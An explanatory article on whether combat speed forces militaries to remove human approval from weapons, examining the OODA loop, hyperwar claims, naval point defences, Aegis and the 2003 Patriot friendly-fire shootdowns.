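# How combat speed turns military decision support into autonomous execution

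## The argument that fast fights remove the human approver

Decision support software, such as a program that ranks possible targets for a staff officer, informs or advises a person who then takes or orders the action. In autonomous execution, a machine acts without a person approving that particular action, as when a gun tracks and shoots at an incoming missile without waiting for its crew. Armed forces use both. Some military writers argue that fast fighting turns decision support into autonomous execution, because a person who has to approve each action becomes the slowest part of the system. Their argument builds on an American fighter pilot's older theory of tempo in combat.

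### The OODA loop

Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force described fighting as a contest between two repeating cycles, now known as OODA loops. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do and acts, and the result gives it something new to observe. On a warship, for example, the radar might detect an object. The crew works out from the object's speed, height and heading that it is a missile and not an airliner, an officer decides to shoot, the ship launches an interceptor, and the radar shows whether it hit.

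Boyd developed this idea by asking why American F-86 fighters beat Soviet-built MiG-15s over Korea, according to INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research. Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), a slide set about his work, lists other cases in which he noticed the same pattern, including Germany's Blitzkrieg of 1940 and Israel's Entebbe raid of 1976. In his own charts, Boyd concluded that a side should operate at "a faster tempo or rhythm" than its adversary. Operational tempo in this sense is the pace at which a force observes, decides and acts compared with its opponent.

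The phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" spread before Boyd had settled its meaning. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* recounts that he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s, still described a plain sequence of four steps in 1989, and sketched the loop only in the early 1990s. He also cared about more than speed. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives an example in which one side runs faster loops but misreads the situation, and its slower opponent keeps the initiative by controlling the pace and shape of events. Later writers on machine-speed war have mostly adopted Boyd's ideas about tempo without his ideas about orientation.

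### Approving, able to veto, absent

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don’t Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) gives the usual labels for the three positions a person can hold in such a loop. "Human in the loop" means the system has a built-in human control, "human on the loop" means it has a human override, and "human out of the loop" means people have little or no part.

An approval step blocks an action until a person approves it. On an armed drone, for example, software may hold the camera on a truck, but the missile stays on its rail until a crew member releases it. A missile that steers itself after launch doesn't change the person's role, because a fire-and-forget munition only carries out a decision that a human has already made, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

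With a veto window, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. Engineers call this management by exception. Automated air defences, for example, can attack a target without human intervention, within limits that people set beforehand. An operator who notices that the system is tracking a friendly aircraft may still be able to stop the attack.

A human is out of the loop when nobody approves the particular strike and nobody can stop it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes weapons that loiter over an area, search for targets autonomously and strike once. A soldier still picks the area and launches the weapon, but may not know which vehicle it will hit.

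If a person can only veto a strike, the weapon fires when they hesitate past the veto window, whereas a weapon that needs their approval does not fire until they give it. The two roles look alike on an organisation chart.

### Decision time

Which of these roles is workable depends partly on decision time, the seconds left for a person after everything else has taken its share. For a defender it is a subtraction:

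*decision time = time from the threat's appearance to the last useful moment for hitting it − detection − computation − the defending weapon's own flight*

The available time has to cover the sensor's confirmation that something is there, the computation of the threat's track and the aiming solution, and the interceptor's flight to meet the threat at a safe distance. A person has to read the display, form a judgement and press a button in the time that remains. If the person needs longer than that, a weapon that waits for approval fires too late. Detection, computation and flight can even take longer than the time available, in which case no human order could arrive in time, however quick or well trained the officer.

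Better software can give the human approver more time to decide. When a missile's arrival time is fixed, quicker detection and computation leave more seconds for the decision. The approver has less time when the missile is faster, when it is first detected later, or when the decision must come before the opponent's next move. In that last case, quicker software on the opponent's side brings the deadline forward, so the time available depends on how fast the two sides act.

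### Hyperwar

The boldest claims about machines and tempo use the term "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the artificial intelligence company SparkCognition, gave the word its present meaning in "On Hyperwar" (U.S. Naval Institute, July 2017). In the Second World War it had referred to fighting in many theatres at once. Allen and Husain redefined it as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, making each cycle nearly instantaneous. People would set broad goals, and machines would plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions without further input. Both men had a stake in the business they were describing, since Husain ran SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board.

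The article opens with a story set in January 2018, a few months before its publication. A swarm of autonomous weapons attacks an American destroyer after a cyber attack has compromised its sensors and locked its defences. Sailors unlock some of the defences but have seconds or less to act, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. In a companion scene set in May 2027, software on another destroyer defeats the cyber attack within microseconds and calls the crew to battle stations on its own. With a sweep of his hand, the captain launches a battery of autonomous aircraft, which fight the enemy's machines. The ship takes hits and loses sailors but survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that people had nearly put the ship at risk at almost every point where they had to act.

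This is fiction, so it illustrates the claim without supporting it, but it describes the human role more exactly than the definition does. The captain authorises the defence once, for the whole battle, and no longer approves each engagement.

Allen and Husain credited machine decision making with four advantages: a practically unlimited supply of decisions from software that does not tire, perfect coordination of many sensors and weapons, simpler logistics, and skills that one machine can copy to another. The last two have little to do with speed. Allen and Husain predicted that tactical cycles would shrink to fractions of a second and that "the decisive edge" would go to the side whose machines decide and act more autonomously and concurrently. They added that America's adversaries were already "moving forward aggressively".

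The pair's 2018 follow-up, *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (U.S. Naval Institute), argues that the acceleration comes in almost equal parts from AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports command decisions, and that autonomous weapons alone do not define hyperwar. On this account, the pressure on the human approver starts in headquarters software, well before anyone lets a machine decide to fire.

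Husain restated the case in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, an article in the US National Defense University's journal PRISM (NDU Press, 2021). He wrote that if forces applied AI to every step of the OODA loop, the loop could "collapse on itself", and an enemy with a much slower loop would be unable to respond. He also argued that a small force of AI-controlled drones could always outmanoeuvre a larger conventional force at the points that mattered. As evidence that machines can do the work, he cited simulated dogfights organised by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in 2020, in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot. He also cited his own company's software for recognising when an aircraft should abandon a take-off, which he said outdid people in timeliness and accuracy. Both tasks are narrow, and the take-off result is a company's account of its own product.

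He had been more guarded in an August 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet. He said that pulling the trigger might need a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and that the choice to start hostilities rests with people. He also warned that too little human control too soon would compromise safety, while too much would leave a force vulnerable to an enemy with tighter decision loops.

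MeriTalk's *Does U.S. Have the AI Smarts for the Coming Hyperwar* (2018) covered a report on adapting NATO, in which a committee led by Allen warned that the next world war could be a hyperwar and named North Korea, China and Russia as working on the capability. Some Chinese scholars write of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for humans to control. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, mentioned the phrase in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and thought it might take several decades before war pushed the limits of human speed.

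### A narrower version from 2026

A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, makes a more restrained version of the argument. The essay argues that AI decision-support tools can cut the time for the observe and orient steps to nearly zero but cannot compress a human decision, so a person at the "decide" step limits how fast the cycle can run. As the tools improve, the human decision takes up a larger share of the cycle's time. An adversary willing to let the machine decide as well would run the cycle orders of magnitude faster.

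The writer argues for removing people only from "a specific class of decisions", in settings where the gap in speed between attack and defence is becoming the determining factor, and says they add value in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel work. The first candidate is network defence, because cyber effects put fewer lives at stake than strikes do. The second, proposed with more hesitation, is lethal decisions. Here the writer points out that people have long been doing less of the work of hitting a target: a soldier aims a rifle himself, a controller on the ground marks the target for a laser-guided bomb, and an operator only types coordinates into a GPS-guided one. A person still chose the target in each case, but newer systems can make that choice too.

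Much of the essay concerns what an approver in a fast system does. A reviewer who redoes the machine's analysis uses up most of the time the machine saved, while one who doesn't does little more than sign off. The essay recommends that armed forces slow the system or narrow its task until the review is genuine, or else admit that the decision is effectively autonomous and design controls accordingly.

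### The four premises

The common argument in these writings has four premises:

1. Some contests leave less time than a person needs.
2. A machine can act within that time.
3. The side that waits for a person loses.
4. Rivals will not wait.

The conclusion is that in fast fights armed forces will have to let machines act without a person approving each action. Allen and Husain apply this to nearly all of war, while the Cipher Brief writer applies it only to a limited class of fights.

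Whether there is too little time depends on physics and human reaction, so the subtraction above can answer that question for each mission. Writers often make a more general claim. A September commentary in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that machine-speed systems will probably negate whatever modest advantages people have in deciding. This also assumes that the machines are accurate, since a fast machine can still fire at the wrong thing. To be useful, a machine has to act within the available time and choose the right target often enough.

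The claim that the waiting side loses is also a strong one. Waiting nearly always puts a side at some disadvantage, but the argument holds only if that disadvantage outweighs the harm from the mistakes an approver would have caught.

A ship under missile attack faces the same deadline whether or not the attacker's own forces keep human approval, so the argument for removing the approver there doesn't depend on what rivals will do. The premise about rivals matters when both sides could, in principle, take their time. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, argued that adversaries were already investing heavily and that if the United States lagged, it would decide more slowly and be easier to surprise. Critics dispute that a faster rival forces the other side to copy it.

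Different missions put different premises to the test:

| Mission | Premise it mainly tests | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ship defence guns and missiles | Too little time; a machine can act | Does a missile close to the ship leave the crew any decision time? |
| Patriot missile system | A machine can act | If the system picks the wrong target, can a person stop it within the veto window? |
| Hypersonic missiles and mass raids | Too little time | Do higher speed and larger numbers use up the seconds that were left? |
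| Attack and interceptor drones in Ukraine | Too little time | Did speed remove the approval, or did jamming or a shortage of pilots? |
| Electronic warfare and network defence | Too little time; a machine can act | Are the exchanges too fast for any person to join? |
| AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran | The side that waits loses | Did the enemy impose the pace, or did the attacker choose it? |
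| Language-model staff agents | The side that waits loses | Does faster headquarters work require action without approval? |
| Nuclear launch | The side that waits loses | Can a short deadline coexist with a human decision? |

The premise about rivals needs evidence from all of these missions showing what other armed forces have actually handed over to machines.

### Lost links and too few operators

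Lost communications or a shortage of operators can also remove the human approver, so a weapon that acts without approval is not, by itself, evidence that speed was the cause. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, its pilot cannot approve the attack, and the drone either finishes it alone or fails, even if the pilot had plenty of time to think. In a shortage, someone could approve any one of the actions, but there are not enough people to approve them all.

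Writers on hyperwar mention these causes but tend not to separate them. The 2017 U.S. Naval Institute article lists three drawbacks of remotely piloted aircraft: signal delay, which makes high-speed air combat difficult; jamming and lost communications; and the strain of war on the pilots. Only signal delay is a problem of speed. Husain imagines middle powers fielding AI-flown aircraft because they cannot afford to train pilots to American standards. That argument depends on a shortage of skilled people and would hold even if air combat were slow.

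The effects of numbers and speed are hardest to separate when one person watches many machines. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* describes how vast numbers of cheap drones change what any human can perceive, decide and authorise in time. An operator with ample time for one target has very little for each of fifty. To the operator this feels like a problem of speed, but more operators would solve it. Extra operators would not help against a single missile that leaves no time to decide.

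The cause of losing human approval can be identified by what would restore it. If a link that the enemy cannot jam would restore it, the cause was communications, and if more trained crews would, the cause was a shortage of people. Speed is the cause only if the force has a working link and enough people but still too little time for approval.

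## Ship defence guns and missiles that fire on their own

Navies stopped requiring human approval for some engagements more than forty years ago because of the anti-ship missile. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles supplied by the Soviet Union. Bode and Watts (2021) write in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, that the loss increased existing concern that ships could not react fast enough. The US Navy responded with Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot a target without its crew. The Navy tested it at sea in 1977 and production began a year later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*.

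### How Phalanx works

Phalanx combines a 20 mm rotary gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and a computer. It is a ship's last layer of defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences.

Phalanx's search radar sweeps the air around the ship. For each object the radar detects, the computer works out speed and course, then checks whether the object is approaching the ship, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. The test depends only on how the object moves, and Phalanx does not check whether an aircraft is friendly. If an object meets these criteria, the tracking radar locks on and the computer calculates where to aim. Once the gun fires, the radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to close the gap between them. It then assesses whether the target is destroyed, stops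 firing and resumes searching.

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes two ways the crew can run this sequence. In manual mode the computer identifies a threat and displays "recommend fire", and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode the computer picks the target, fires and judges the result itself, though the operator can still break off the engagement with an override. Sailors control the gun from a panel nearby or from another in the combat information centre, where the crew follows the battle. Switching from manual to automatic mode turns decision support into autonomous execution without changing the radar or software.

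An operator can override the weapon, but has very little time to do so. Kunstmann (2025), writing for the Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, states that the Navy created such weapons to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. An operator who waits to see what the gun is shooting at has probably waited too long to stop the first burst. Choosing the mode beforehand, when the crew knows whether friendly aircraft are nearby, gives more useful control.

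Phalanx also has a land version, which the United States and Britain have deployed to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, Army sensors detect a mortar round, alarms warn soldiers in the open, and software predicts the round's path and passes the data to the gun. The land gun fires shells that self-destruct in the air, because those that miss would otherwise fall on people around the base.

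### How much Aegis does without the crew

Aegis is a larger system that connects a warship's main radar and computers to missiles with a much longer range than the gun. Its automation follows if-then rules that the crew writes, called doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a Naval War College paper by US Navy commander Christi Montgomery, explains these rules. In an invented example, if an object is flying towards the ship below a certain height and above a certain speed, and sends no friendly reply, Aegis treats it as hostile. The reply comes through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio signal requesting identification.

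Crews load these rules before a deployment, using what they know about threats in the region, and should rewrite them when the ship moves elsewhere. In automatic operation, people therefore make part of the decision to shoot days or weeks in advance, about a type of object rather than the specific one that appears.

The crew can also choose how much Aegis does without them. In the most manual setting, people use the displays to judge a contact and order each step. With more automation, the software classifies the contact, calculates how to hit it and selects a weapon, then waits for permission to fire. In the most automatic setting, it also launches the weapon, and the crew can only watch and intervene.

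According to Montgomery, the US Navy does not normally use that last setting. It deliberately requires a person to act before a launch, through both the doctrine statements and the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key-operated control that enables or disables the missile launchers. Operators she interviewed gave two reasons. They regard lethal force as the commanding officer's responsibility, even though the captain may delegate some duties to a tactical action officer. They also don't trust the system enough, because they find it hard to predict how the doctrine statements will interact and know that turbulent air and nearby coastlines can make a radar show objects that aren't there or miss ones that are.

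Many American ships carry both Phalanx and Aegis, so one crew may have a gun that fires automatically and missiles that need the captain's approval to fire. The difference makes sense because Phalanx can only hit things that are already close to the ship, while an Aegis missile can hit an airliner or a friendly jet many kilometres away.

Crews of ships without Aegis can have a similar choice with the Ship Self-Defense System, software that links a ship's radars, guns, short-range missiles and decoys. According to the Navy's training text, they can use it as an aid that displays "recommend engage", or set it to fire the weapons, jam an incoming missile's radar and launch decoys on its own.

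### The seconds left for a person

An illustrative calculation shows when a captain's approval stops being practical. Radar cannot see far past the curve of the Earth, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden until it crosses the radar horizon. With heights in metres, the distance to that horizon in kilometres is roughly

*4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)*

For an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, this puts the horizon at 27.6 km. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 8 km away, and that tracking it and flying an interceptor out take 18 seconds in total. The missile covers 19.6 km between the horizon and the point of interception.

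| | Missile at 306 m/s (about Mach 0.9) | Missile at 1,020 m/s (about Mach 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to interception | 64 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Tracking and interceptor flight | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Left for a person | 46 seconds | about 1 second |

An officer can read a display, question an operator and give an order in 46 seconds, but not in one second. The Navy's training text is consistent with the slower case, giving less than a minute for the whole sequence from first detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it.

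The result depends on where the radar is. Raising the antenna to 30 m extends the horizon by about 4 km and gives the crew 4 more seconds against the faster missile. A radar aircraft overhead helps far more, because its radar can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. If it detected the same missile at 60 km, the crew would have about 33 seconds.

Earlier detection doesn't help much at the range where Phalanx fights. A missile 2 km away reaches the ship in under 7 seconds at the lower speed and in 2 seconds at the higher one. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. US officials said the missile had come within about a mile of the ship, roughly five seconds from impact if the missile was flying at the lower speed.

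Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack in which Mach 3 missiles hit an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef. The ship's Aegis system is set to require permission to fire, and the crew has less than five seconds when the alarm sounds. She argues from this that requiring human permission because the crew distrusts the machine becomes more dangerous as such missiles spread. She is right about how little time crews have, but their distrust is also a reason to require permission, and shorter deadlines don't make the radar or the rules more reliable.

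### When the wrong target was hit

The worst error involving Aegis happened when people were making the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. He decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of a possible threat. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data.

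Supporters of automation can fairly cite this case, since the machine's data were right and people misread them, but it is weaker evidence for removing the person who approves firing. The correct altitude would have made an attack look less likely, but it would not have identified the aircraft as an airliner, and a badly written rule could also have classed it as hostile. Four minutes is also far longer than the deadlines in the table, so the captain made the wrong decision under much less time pressure than those deadlines impose.

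Two Phalanx accidents in the 1990s had different causes. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to draw off an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It wrongly selected the chaff as a target and fired, hitting the Missouri with several rounds. In June 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft instead of the practice target the aircraft was towing. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators blamed an officer for giving the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the way.

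Navies have since had a much longer test in the Red Sea. Houthi forces began attacking ships there in late 2023, and by December 2024 they had tried to engage US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). At least two errors in that campaign involved friendly aircraft. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but its missiles missed because of a radar fault, according to a report carried by Ubirata Online. The more serious error came on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman.

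Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the strike group had spent several hours that night defending itself against Houthi missiles and drones. Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They had the two jets marked as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The ship launched two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

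The captain decided to shoot. Navy investigators called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

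That technology was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists intermittent failures in the IFF system, repeated losses of the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and a radar problem on the surveillance aircraft overhead. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The sailors on watch didn't know the IFF system was not working. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group it was supposed to protect.

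A person approved each shot but missed the mistake, because the captain and his team were relying on the same wrong information as the machine. Speed may have contributed indirectly. Once the crew had mistaken a jet for a missile, they thought they had only as long as a missile would give them, even though a jet coming in to land would have allowed more time to ask. But the error had built up over hours and weeks. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer supervising the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports.

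It is unclear whether an automatic mode would have done better or worse, partly because the Navy redacted much of the investigation. The mode would have used the same failing IFF data, but the jets' speed and height might not have met its criteria for a missile. The IFF fault also affected other ships. Officials told reporters that the remedies were 15 training initiatives and more than $55 million of repairs to Aegis.

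In these cases, people made the decisions that killed the most people and the one that led to the loss of a Navy jet in the Red Sea, while the clearest machine error damaged a battleship. This doesn't prove the machines are safer, because crews keep Aegis out of its automatic setting most of the time, so it has had few chances to make such errors. The Army's Patriot missiles, which crews ran with more automation, shot down allied jets in 2003.

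### Why navies met little opposition

Automatic defences spread widely with little of the debate that now surrounds autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts cite estimates that 89 countries operate air defence systems with some automation, and that more than 45 have the short-range systems carried on ships.

Phalanx's autonomy is easier to accept partly because the gun mostly shoots at missiles, which carry nobody, and a mistaken shot at one usually wastes only ammunition. It also covers a small area, where a crew can keep track of friendly aircraft more easily than a drone operator can keep track of civilians in a town. The crew would die if the gun fired too late, so they have an obvious interest in watching it. American policy reflects this reasoning by exempting such defences from the extra review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

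Even people who want to protect human approval tend to make the same exception. In April 2026 ARI, an American AI policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, except by time-critical defensive systems. In the example above, a five-second minimum would make it impossible to stop the Mach 3 missile at 8 km. ARI also points out that engineers can trace why an older rule-based system such as Aegis fired, but often can't do this for software that has learned from data.

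Bode and Watts dispute that these defences are harmless. They think governments came to accept a very small human role in air defence without debating it, and that this acceptance now lowers the standard for other weapons. They argue that an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it and be able to question its choices. At machine speed, they say, even a formal approval step can become just a limited time to veto. The Gettysburg case supports their concern about operators' understanding, though the machine wasn't acting alone in that case.

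The exception is also harder to defend as these weapons take on new targets. Later versions of Phalanx can engage small boats and helicopters, and Bode and Watts note that the upgraded Russian AK-630M-2 naval gun can fire at troops on shore. Boats and helicopters carry people, and boats are slow. A boat moving at 40 knots takes more than three minutes to cover 4 km, which gives an officer enough time to look at it and decide whether to fire.

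## The Patriot missile system and the limits of a human veto

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews ran their Patriot air defence missiles largely automatically and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The investigations that followed show in unusual detail what a person can do when a fast machine has picked the wrong target.

A Patriot crew can switch between an approval step, which engineers call management by consent, and a veto window, or management by exception.

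### Two modes on one weapon

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers sit at screens. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, largely by how it flies. According to MIT Technology Review, the soldiers see the classification as an icon and have to call up the object's speed and other data separately. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

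John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he explains that Patriot's semi-automatic mode fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while its automatic mode fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence how the computer chooses what to shoot.

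One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

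In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles because the engagements were too complex and fast for a person to take part in each step. Patriot's record in that war is in doubt. Bode and Watts contrast official claims that it destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel with a congressional report that put the figure below 9%. The Army nonetheless emerged from the war confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper that, by his own account, had no effect.

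### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado attack aircraft were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed such a missile heading straight for them. They sent a friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. Both airmen aboard died instantly.

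The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than 10 seconds for the same decision. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first icon and the final classification. The difference matters because ten seconds, unlike a minute, may be too short to question an icon.

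The British inquiry found a chain of causes, most of which had arisen before the Tornado appeared on the screen:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq.
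- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- The planners who set the route home had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the shootdown more to the aircraft. Its investigators concluded that the IFF failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado and that the crew had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes.

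The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot rather than merely failing to veto it. Bode and Watts cite an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh from training, decided to fire. If a person did approve the shot, semi-automatic operation would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew had an approval step and used it to agree with the computer.

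### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in theory put a person back in charge of every shot.

Eleven days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. One Patriot battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and told battalion headquarters, where operators also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also identified the jet as a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery's position. Each report made the others more convincing, but all came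 from Patriot equipment and could share the same fault. Headquarters then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the officer directing the battle at headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired.

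In Central Command's version, a person wrongly decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's, nobody made that decision because the commanders had created an approval step that looked like a routine preparation. Army sources who spoke to Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had accompanied the battalion before the shooting, support Hawley on this point. Riggs (2004) wrote in *Blue On Blue* that the order set off an automated launch. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone had checked.

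The accounts also differ on what the computer was tracking. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found White's jet instead. The disagreement may be impossible to resolve because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

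An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would be disciplined.

### Crews that held their fire

The same night, about 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen first showed the other F/A-18 as an unknown object, then as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say the officers there had orders to launch but looked at the flight data first, and did not fire. Their battery was further from the front, so they had more time. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that White's jet had seemed to threaten. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its commanders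 no longer trusted the screen and did nothing. The sources believed these tracks, too, were friendly aircraft.

These accounts rely on unnamed soldiers, but they show that people could overrule Patriot when they had time or a reason for doubt. The Army could have given the crews who shot down the aircraft more reason for doubt. A battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Patriot crews were also at risk from friendly fire. On 25 March an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked onto him, fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one, though nobody was hurt.

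The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why even rare errors were dangerous. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If, hypothetically, one sortie in 10,000 had produced a convincing false missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. The board judged that a largely automatic procedure, with operators who trusted the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

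### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

They traced the shootings to the design. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but developers kept looking for technical fixes, and training courses never covered the problem. Training consisted mainly of drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers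 had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He later went further and wrote that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The supervisor has to stay alert while nothing happens, then understand an unfamiliar situation within seconds, usually after months in which the machine has done the work that would have built that understanding.

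Hawley had predicted such accidents, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board, working separately, also called for more operator control and for training on confusing situations. The board gave equal attention to two problems that better supervision would not have fixed. The IFF equipment performed very poorly, and even a well-trained lieutenant would have received no IFF reply from the Tornado. The links between American air defences were also too weak to give a battery a full picture of the sky.

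### What changed after 2003

The quickest change was to go back to requiring approval before firing. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, so someone outside the battery had to authorise each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often left too little time for this, which effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

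The U.S. Army (2004) also reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. The largest change to the crew's work was a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. It was supposed to move firing decisions from two people in a cabin to a team with a wider view.

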